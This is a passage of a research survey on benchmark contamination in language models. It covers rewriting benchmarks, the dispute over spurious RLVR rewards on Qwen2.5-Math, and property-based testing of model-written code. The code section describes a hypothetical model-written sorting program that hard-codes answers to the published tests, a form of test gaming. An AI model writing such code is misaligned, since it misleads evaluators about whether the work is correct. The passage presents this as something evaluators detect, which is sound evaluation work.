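The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark in two ways, both of which showed the model every question three times. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general training examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times.

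GPT-4o produced the rewrites. Sixteen of the 20 methods preserve the meaning, for example by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms, translating the question or shuffling the answer options. The table gives fidelity, then resistance under mild contamination, averaged over the ten models. ITD and MPA each combine several edits.

| Rewrite | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
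| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 / 0.923 | 1 / 0.882 | 1 / 0.794 | 1 / 0.748 | 1 / 0.709 |
| Meaningless web link added | 0.924 / 0.927 | 0.948 / 0.885 | 0.935 / 0.800 | 0.885 / 0.751 | 0.996 / 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 / 0.924 | 0.935 / 0.888 | 0.922 / 0.794 | 0.864 / 0.748 | 0.964 / 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.802 / 0.911 | 0.761 / 0.880 | 0.779 / 0.784 | 0.742 / 0.744 | 0.962 / 0.966 |
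| ITD | 0.846 / 0.937 | 0.836 / 0.899 | 0.791 / 0.829 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.963 / 0.801 |
| MPA | 0.719 / 0.921 | 0.686 / 0.901 | 0.716 / 0.834 | 0.790 / 0.762 | 0.957 / 0.871 |

None of the 16 methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on every dataset. Small edits preserved most of the clean model's results but barely increased resistance. Heavier combinations increased it by a few hundredths on MMLU and TruthfulQA, but one of them, MPA, also changed the clean model's result on about 30% of the questions.

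Even adding a meaningless web link before the question changed 5% to 12% of the clean models' results on four of the benchmarks. A fidelity of 0.9 is therefore about the most one can expect from any edit, and isn't evidence that the question has changed.

On RepliQA, by contrast, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966, apparently because the models could not use answers they had just memorised in English. The high fidelity on this benchmark means little, because clean models got nearly all the questions about invented people wrong both before and after rewriting.

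The remaining four methods have the language model write new questions and answers based on the old ones. Sun and colleagues tested these only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Resistance is listed here first for mild contamination, then for intensive contamination.

| New questions | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar style, different concept | 0.763 | 0.951 / 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.912 / 0.893 |
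| Recall of facts and basic ideas | 0.766 | 0.979 / 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.971 / 0.965 |
| Applying a concept | 0.728 | 0.951 / 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.942 / 0.930 |
| Analysing relationships | 0.763 | 0.976 / 0.974 | 0.666 | 0.970 / 0.964 |
| None (unchanged benchmark) | 1 | 0.923 / 0.870 | 1 | 0.882 / 0.852 |

All four had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark. With the best one, training on MMLU changed about 3% of results instead of 12%. But their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77, close to chance. A model that scores 75% on each of two unrelated tests will have matching results on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the paired questions.

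### When the stored answer becomes wrong

Low fidelity sometimes means that the rewritten question no longer matches its stored answer. One TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?" The MPA version adds a passage about democratic principles and changes the question to the minimum voting age in the United States. The original names no country, and voting ages differ between countries, so a good answer can't be one specific age. The answer to the rewritten question is 18, so the stored answer is wrong.

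A rewrite that changes the correct answer but leaves the answer key unchanged does more harm than one that makes the question harder. A clean model that answers the new question correctly loses a mark, while a contaminated model that repeats the memorised answer gains one, so the rewrite increases the contaminated model's advantage.

New questions have a related problem, because the language model also writes the answer key. In one case, GPT-4o turned an MMLU question about everyday moral judgements into one about the definition of moral wrong, and an expert disagreed with its answer. In another, a question asking for the products of a simple chemical reaction became one comparing that reaction with others of the same type. Sun and colleagues conclude that low-fidelity rewrites need checking by hand, which removes much of the effort saved by using a model.

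### What the two measures leave out

Sun and colleagues rewrote GSM8K questions but kept the original numbers, so memorised answers stay correct. They did not test templates with recomputed answers, so the low resistance to contamination they found is not evidence against such templates.

Resistance also counts real learning as failure. If training on GSM8K makes a model better at arithmetic, it will solve more of the rewritten problems, and resistance will fall even if it has memorised none of the originals. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a gain of this kind, in which training on some test items also raised scores on others that the model had not seen.

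Memorised answers can't explain all of the changes. Under mild contamination, the ten models' accuracy on the original GSM8K questions rose by 11.5 points on average, but their results changed on 25.2% of the questions. They must have gone from wrong to right on about 18.4% of the questions and from right to wrong on about 6.8%. Fine-tuning caused these new errors in some way other than memorisation, but each one lowers resistance just as a memorised answer does.

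High resistance is not always a merit either, because memorising answers adds little to the score on questions that a clean model already answers well. This could partly explain why the questions about basic facts have high resistance.

Whether every question needs to match is debatable. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper studies a different remedy, which leaves the questions alone and changes how a contaminated model chooses its words, but judging success poses the same problem because faults in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

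Hou and colleagues also think that a single right or wrong mark is too noisy. They sample many answers to each question, estimate the probability that the model solves it, and average the absolute differences between these probabilities and the clean model's. This average still has the weakness seen with RepliQA, because a remedy that makes the model fail everything will match a weak clean model on most questions. They therefore group the questions by the clean model's probability of solving them and give each group equal weight.

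A rewritten benchmark needs to match the original on every question if the aim is to find out which problems a model can solve, but not if the aim is to measure overall ability. Two versions of a school exam can measure the same skill even if a pupil gets question 3 right in one and wrong in the other. Similarly, a rewrite with low fidelity is not a copy of the old test, but it could still be a fair replacement.

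### Leaking half the questions

Opoku and Banahene separated memory of particular questions from general learning. They took 200 GSM8K questions and had a language model reword each one twice, keeping the numbers and answer the same. Then they fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture that included 100 of the questions in their original wording. A general change in arithmetic ability would affect both halves, so they measured the effect of the leak as the change in performance on the 100 leaked questions minus the change on the other 100.

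Averaged over four training runs per model, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on the rewordings, which the models had never seen. Comparing accuracy on the two versions would reveal only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%). One model, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained slightly more on the rewordings than on the original text, so the comparison would have shown no sign of contamination.

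General improvement can't explain the 19-point gain, because it would have raised scores on the unleaked half too. But the gain doesn't all reflect new knowledge. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the unleaked questions, and much of its measured gain came from avoiding that drop on the leaked ones.

On ARC-Challenge, the effect of a leak depended on how much of each item was reworded. A leak that added 49 points on the original wording added 51 when only the question was reworded, since the memorised option was still there to choose. It added about 20 points when the options were reworded as well. In a control run with the same training but no leak, no effect was larger than 2 points. No one had read the reworded options, so some may contain errors.

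Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated models, whose scores fell to roughly zero on reworded MATH problems, were much smaller and had learned almost no mathematics. Models with more general training can probably match a reworded question to the original in their training data, which makes rewording a weaker remedy for the models people use.

### Rewording without a clean model

Most commercial models have no clean version. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions that GPT-4o had reworded in two ways. The paraphrases use different words, and the indirect versions describe a key person or thing instead of naming it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

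| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 7 points on the indirect versions, which Reddy M and Karmakar attribute to reliance on familiar wording. They say that a model that only reasoned would show no drop. But an indirect question adds a step, because the model first has to work out what the description refers to. A model that had never seen MMLU would probably do worse too, and the experiment does not measure how much worse.

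Several of the numbers are also doubtful. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest the model stored the ideas behind the questions without their exact words, but the scoring program may have failed to parse its replies. The results by subject show an average drop of 11.5 points for the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

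They take the largest drops, 19.8 points each in law and ethics, as support for contamination. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of that size is only three or four questions, so a few faulty rewrites could cause it. The drops also only loosely match the results of their web search for MMLU questions. Science and mathematics had the largest share of questions found online (18.1%) and the humanities the smallest (10.3%), yet mathematics fell by only 5 points.

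They also hid parts of 513 questions and asked the models to restore them, which flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. But restoring one missing word was enough for a question to be flagged, and that word can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence. The option-guessing version is not conclusive either, since Islam and colleagues saw it occasionally succeed on newly written questions.

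The experiment shows that some scores depend on wording. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each scored 14.6 points lower on the indirect versions, which is probably a larger drop than chance would produce with 100 questions. But the experiment can't show how much of that drop is due to memorisation.

Dekoninck and colleagues use other models to correct for differences in difficulty, which partly replaces the missing control. They tested their method on models they had contaminated themselves. It detected 89% of the contaminated models when the comparison used reworded questions and 98% when it used new questions of the same type. Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions can therefore often reveal contamination, even if rewording hides much of its effect. They point out that contamination among the reference models only makes the test less likely to classify a clean model as contaminated.

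### Replacing fixed benchmarks

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for giving up fixed benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when someone reorders the answers, rewords the questions or adds distractions, and the paper attributes this to using fixed tests when models train on the whole web. It proposes generating questions during evaluation, so that no model can have seen those particular questions before. It argues that the remaining weaknesses of generated tests can be solved, while those of fixed tests are inherent.

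The conclusion about particular items holds if the generator can produce enough different questions. The falling scores are weaker support because, without a clean control, they show that models are fragile but not that fixed benchmarks caused the fragility.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, new questions were the only kind of rewrite that consistently reduced the effect of contamination, but they also changed which questions clean models could answer. Evaluators still have to establish that a generated test covers the same subject, is suitably difficult and has correct answers. In a 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues proposed criteria for judging generated benchmarks and found that no existing generated benchmark fully met them.

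## Can fresh problems show whether a training gain was real?

When a model's benchmark score rises after further training, the model may have become better at the task, or the training may have made it easier for the model to recall test answers it had already seen. In 2025, researchers used fresh problems to try to settle a dispute of this kind. A model's mathematics score had risen by more than 20 points under training that gave no information about which answers were right.

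### Rewards that ignore the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems that a checker can mark. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program makes rewarded answers more probable. GRPO, a popular version of the method, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

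If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73, which makes its tokens more likely, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which makes its tokens less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker's marks with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before the training.

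| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Rewards assigned by coin toss can't teach a model mathematics, and nobody in the dispute thinks they did. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* states in its abstract that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability. The disagreement is about what the training brought out in Qwen but not in Llama. Qwen might have memorised the test answers. It might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps. Or training might have made Qwen use helpful habits it already had more often, such as working in code or putting the answer where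 the scoring program reads it.

### Finishing the question from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that Qwen had seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
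| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The LiveMathBench questions come from a version dated May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out. The two AIME rows make a better comparison because they cover successive years of the same competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six questions from 2024 and none from 2025. If the two years were equally easy to complete, the chance that all six would come from 2024 is about 1%.

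Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Llama3.1-8B is a poor comparison, because it correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete questions in the same setting. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, is a fairer one. It correctly answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Some questions can evidently be answered, or guessed, without their endings, but probably not half of them.

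Wu and colleagues found the same signs in Qwen3, the next generation. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions and none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The finished version, Qwen3-14B, completed only 7.4% of MATH-500. Further training seems to have made the model less likely to reproduce memorised text.

The completions suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the MATH-500 questions, but the 21-point gain may not have come from recalling the answers.

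### A generator of arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if mathematical skill explained the gain, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a longer expression, it joins two shorter ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The expressions have 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is:

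45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model will almost never get every digit right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0 and training would have little to work with. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

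The first deduction depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 scores 0.9998, although a model could reach that answer by adding the two squares and ignoring everything else. An answer of 8500 scores 0.495, and an answer of 0 scores 0. The reward therefore measures how close an answer is, so it can rise without the model solving a larger share of the problems.

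Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model's results improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains were small on five-step problems and tended to disappear on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour worse answers, made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards.

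Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out strong mathematical skill as the explanation and point to contamination.

### Is freshness the only difference?

That conclusion doesn't follow, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and probability, mostly in short word problems, while RandomCalculation consists entirely of long sums with awkward decimals. The difficulty, reward and training also differ. For the MATH-500 result, the model was trained on one collection of problems and tested on another. For the arithmetic result, a new copy of the model was trained and tested on problems from the same generator. So the experiment doesn't show whether the model that gained 20 points on MATH-500 had also gained on fresh problems.

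The habits explanation also predicts little gain on RandomCalculation. Writing a short program can help a model organise a word problem, even if it has to guess what the program would print. RandomCalculation's long expressions are already organised, so only the exact arithmetic remains.

Wu and colleagues' own account of how random rewards work raises a similar problem. Random rewards should push each token's probability up and down equally on average. But GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far the probability can move in one round of training, typically to within 20% of its old value. Above the upper limit, rewards stop pushing the probability up but penalties still push it down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens. Clipping favours what the model already tends to write, because a token that is already likely may be unable to reach its upper limit. For example, a token with a probability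 of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit affects it and the net push is upward. A token at 0.5 can cross both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such advantage.

Qwen's answers typically have high probabilities on MATH-500, which Wu and colleagues attribute to contamination, and probabilities of about 0.5 on ten-step arithmetic. But a model can also be less confident because a problem is harder for it. If this account of clipping is right, random rewards should fail on any sufficiently hard test, whether or not the model has seen it.

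The researchers also measured how much text the model's responses shared before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take this difference as a sign that training led the model to produce answers it had already memorised. The comparison has the same weakness, because two attempts at a long calculation may diverge after the first wrong digit.

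Researchers disagree about whether clipping is responsible. Shao and colleagues found no robust gain from random rewards when they switched clipping off. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried two training algorithms without this kind of bias, and performance stayed flat under random rewards, as theory predicts. With GRPO, performance rose on one random seed and fell on another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it and sometimes declined with it. Because the direction of the effect can depend on the seed, one or two training curves, including those on RandomCalculation, are weak evidence for any explanation.

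### Code, boxes and chat formatting

Shao and colleagues base their explanation on the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, which they could observe and manipulate. Before any extra training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained code, which it could not run. It was right on 60.9% of the questions where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

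The model might simply write less code for harder questions, so the researchers also prompted it to use code by making it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This fits the difference between the two model families, since more code helps only a model that uses it effectively.

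Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if it contained no Python, the gain disappeared. But when they added the same condition to the reward for wrong answers, the gain on MATH-500 remained.

The layout of the prompt matters just as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had not been trained on conversations, yet the usual test wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards brought Shao and colleagues' model to about 70.8%, so leaving out the template would have achieved as much without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even a meaningless prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default one.

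Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the original model with ordinary prompting. The gain from random rewards disappears by that standard, but the model trained with correct rewards still scores higher, at about 78.5%.

None of this rules out recall. The template also reduced the model's success on truncated MATH-500 questions, from 53.6% to 20.2%, so training that overcomes the template's effect may restore recall of memorised answers as well as other abilities. Wu and colleagues also found Python in some of the answers to truncated questions, which suggests that Qwen may have memorised solutions written in code.

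But the template also lowered scores on tests that Qwen could not recite. Without it, the average score over 16 attempts per question rose from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025 and from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench. These gains of about one problem and four problems are too small to be sure of, but they suggest that a better format can help without memorised answers.

### Gains on tests the model could not recite

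In August 2025 a different group, Wu, Wang and colleagues, replied to Wu and colleagues in *Mirage or Method?*. They looked for tasks that a model was good at but had not memorised. One was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama3.1-8B could complete any of its truncated questions exactly. The table gives scores before training and after training with three kinds of reward.

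| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

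On Operation, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points, more than on MATH-500, and even Llama gained 8.8. So spurious gains can occur without a leaked test. *Mirage or Method?* attributes them to a good match between model and task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts is right. The match doesn't fully explain the gains, since Llama started out much better at Operation than Qwen but gained less. Some of Qwen's gain may again come from format, because rewarding format alone added 10 points.

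*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that a model's strength matters more than contamination. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, gained much less. But the paper notes that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500. The result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out recall of memorised answers.

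The theory in that paper also doesn't explain the gain. When n of the G answers in a group are right, random marking removes an average of n(G − n)/G from the useful signal. According to the paper, this loss shrinks as a strong model gets more answers right. But n(G − n)/G is also the size of the whole signal under correct marking, so on average random marking leaves no useful signal to produce a gain. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but the improvement must come from something else.

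In an October 2026 experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* further trained a partly trained version of OLMo-2 with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of mathematics problems. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning came before the string, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The random tokens on their own had a sharply different effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so models outside the Qwen family can also gain a great deal under the right conditions. The training questions contained no actual problems, so the model could not practise recalling answers from them. However, the held-out problems may have appeared in its earlier training data, and the new training could have made those answers easier to retrieve.

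### Looking inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for recall since the original study. It repeats the partial-prompt test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards, using MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. The model had become better at answering even truncated versions of these questions, but it showed no such improvement on LiveMathBench. Overcoming the chat template might account for some of the gain on MATH-500, but a general gain in skill would not normally help the model answer a question whose ending is missing.

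Yan and colleagues also measured how predictable the text was to the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, MATH-500 answers became more predictable, while the full text, including the question, became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one restored many correct answers, and the results suggested that the model retrieves them in layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated tests.

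Yan and colleagues' method assumes part of what it is meant to show, because it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. The model may have got some of those questions right because it began to use code or a better format. The MinervaMath results make the assumption look doubtful. The researchers chose MinervaMath and MATH-500 because spurious rewards had the largest effects on those two benchmarks. But in the earlier partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 questions. Either the model had memorised answers to questions it could not recite, or something other than recall raised its score.

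LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to format and abilities the model already had. If these factors can produce a small gain on a test the model had not seen, they probably contributed to the larger gain on MATH-500.

### A better matched control

A fairer test would keep the MATH problems and change only the details that memory depends on. An evaluator could pair the original problems with the simple versions from MATH-Perturb, which keep the method but change the answer. The model would train once on a separate collection and take both tests before and after, with the same prompt and the same all-or-nothing marking. The part of the gain that depends on the original items is then:

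gain on originals − gain on variants

Suppose training with random rewards raises the score on the original problems from 50% to 70%. If the score on the variants rises only from 48% to 52%, 16 of the 20 points did not carry over, which would be strong evidence that the model recalled answers. If it rises from 48% to 67%, nearly all of the gain carried over, and skill, code or format would be a better explanation. With MATH-Perturb's 279 problems, even if the difference between the two gains had a standard deviation of 0.7 from problem to problem, the standard error of the average difference would be about 4 points, small enough to tell these outcomes apart. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the result depends on chance.

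No one seems to have published this experiment. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions change, which is evidence against pure recall of answers, but they observed this in the model before the extra training. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by their co-author Nathan Lambert, suggests that this may be because Qwen was trained on near-copies of MATH questions with different numbers. If so, the variants would be familiar too, and a gain on them could reflect practice on a narrow set of question types.

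New competition problems avoid that difficulty, and the two AIME years already provide a rough version of the test. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. We would expect this if much of the 2024 gain came from recall. But each test has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two years' gains is about two to three problems, and the 2025 test may have been harder.

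*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the cause of the spurious gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a routine control. If rewards assigned by coin toss produce most of the improvement on a test, at most the remainder can be attributed to correct marking.

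## What do generated inputs reveal about programs that models write?

In the mathematics tests, a model's answer was usually a number. When the answer is a program, an evaluator can run it on new inputs to test whether it is correct. The evaluator can also give the model new problems to test whether it can write a correct program for a task it has not seen.

Suppose a benchmark asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order, and publishes two examples in which [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] and [9, 4] becomes [4, 9]. An evaluator then generates random lists, this time allowing repeated numbers. As in the earlier sorting task, the evaluator checks that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, including repeats. The table shows how three programs would do.

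| Program | Published examples | Output in order | Same elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A correct sorting function | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stored answers to the two examples; returns any other list unchanged | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sorts the list but drops repeated numbers | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A sorting program that stores the answers to known tests and returns any other list unchanged fails almost at once on generated inputs, because a random list of ten different numbers is already in order only about once in 3.6 million tries. But a correct sorting function passes every test even if the model copied it word for word from its training data, so passing doesn't show whether the model recalled the program or worked it out.

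A program with stored answers does not prove that the model saw the benchmark in training, because the model could have copied the answers from the prompt. *PaT* (2026) notes that the original prompts of MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, contain the test cases.

The program that drops repeats is harder to catch because it fails only on lists that contain a repeat. If the generator draws ten numbers between 1 and 1,000, about 4.4% of lists have one, and 100 lists will expose the fault 99% of the time. If it draws from 1 to 1,000,000, 100 lists will expose the fault less than 0.5% of the time. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the skill of designing generators that find such faults. Its 100 problems require an AI agent to find a rule in a program's documentation and then write a generator targeted enough to make the program break that rule.

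### Faults in programs that pass their tests

Benchmarks of model-written code have long had too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs by using a language model and by altering existing inputs. The extra tests exposed many wrong programs that had passed HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, and MBPP+ has about 35 times as many as MBPP, according to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025).

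Even that many tests miss some faults. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (ICML 2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write property-based tests for benchmark problems. Their method, X-PBT, runs these tests on programs that have already passed the unit tests, which compare the output for particular inputs with a stored answer. The programs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Across MBPP+ and HumanEval, 2.8% to 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of those that also passed the held-out tests still failed a property test.

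A failure can mean that either the program or the property is wrong. A correct program may fail if the model that wrote the property misread the problem. Even a few such errors matter a lot when failure rates are this low. If 3% of correct programs failed because of faulty properties, that would account for most of a 3.6% failure rate.

To check for this, Holloway and colleagues rotated which model wrote the property tests. They concluded that the failure rates did not come from models favouring or penalising their own code, though rotation would not expose a misreading that all the models share. They also examined failures by hand and found that 26% revealed bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions. The other 74% came from either faulty programs or faulty properties.

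*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) gives an idea of how often such properties are wrong. Their agent produced 984 bug reports on popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid. If the same proportion applied to X-PBT, the failure rate after held-out tests would be about 2% to 4%. But false alarms may make up a larger share of the reports on mature packages, which probably contain fewer obvious bugs than freshly written programs.

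If a model's program makes the same mistake as the reference solution, it can pass the benchmark's tests but fail a correct property. The model may have copied the mistake, or it may have made it independently through an ordinary oversight, such as forgetting that a list may be empty. As with the faulty MATH answer keys, a shared mistake suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it.

Other researchers have also found faults in these reference programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which audits code review datasets, reports that 17 reference programs from HumanEval and 8 from MBPP failed stronger tests. Of 164 HumanEval programs labelled as buggy, 12 passed the released tests.

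### StarCoder and CodeLlama

In an earlier study from Virginia Tech, *From Prompts to Properties*, Bose (2025) tested two older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, on 100 problems from each of MBPP and HumanEval. The models listed the properties a correct solution should have, then wrote ten solutions to each problem with those properties in the prompt. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into tests with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random inputs.

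Between 70% and 76% of the extracted properties were valid, 14% to 18% were redundant, and 9% to 13% were missing. Some properties described the output, such as staying within a range, and others described the function's behaviour, such as leaving its input unchanged.

Bose compares the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers and c of them are correct, then, with C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a:

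pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 3 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 71% and pass@10 is 100%. The table gives pass@1 and pass@10 on the ordinary tests, and the share of solutions that satisfied every property. For HumanEval, Bose took the ordinary tests from the examples in the problem descriptions.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | All properties satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
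| StarCoder, MBPP | 49.1 | 58.8 | 52 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | 53.5 | 61.0 | 48 |
| StarCoder, HumanEval | 46.0 | 53.3 | 49 |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 50.0 | 59.4 | 43 |

Another 29% to 32% of solutions satisfied some of the properties, and 18% to 23% failed outright. Bose concludes that unit tests overestimate correctness, because fewer solutions satisfied every property than the pass@10 scores suggest. But pass@10 gives a model ten chances, while the property figure is a share of individual solutions. Pass@1 is the closer comparison, and on it StarCoder did slightly better on the properties than on the ordinary tests, while CodeLlama did 5.5 and 7 points worse on the properties.

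Holloway and colleagues measured a more useful figure, the share of programs that pass the unit tests and then fail a property. The Virginia Tech results still show that these older models often wrote programs that broke rules the models had just been given.

### The same problem in a new story

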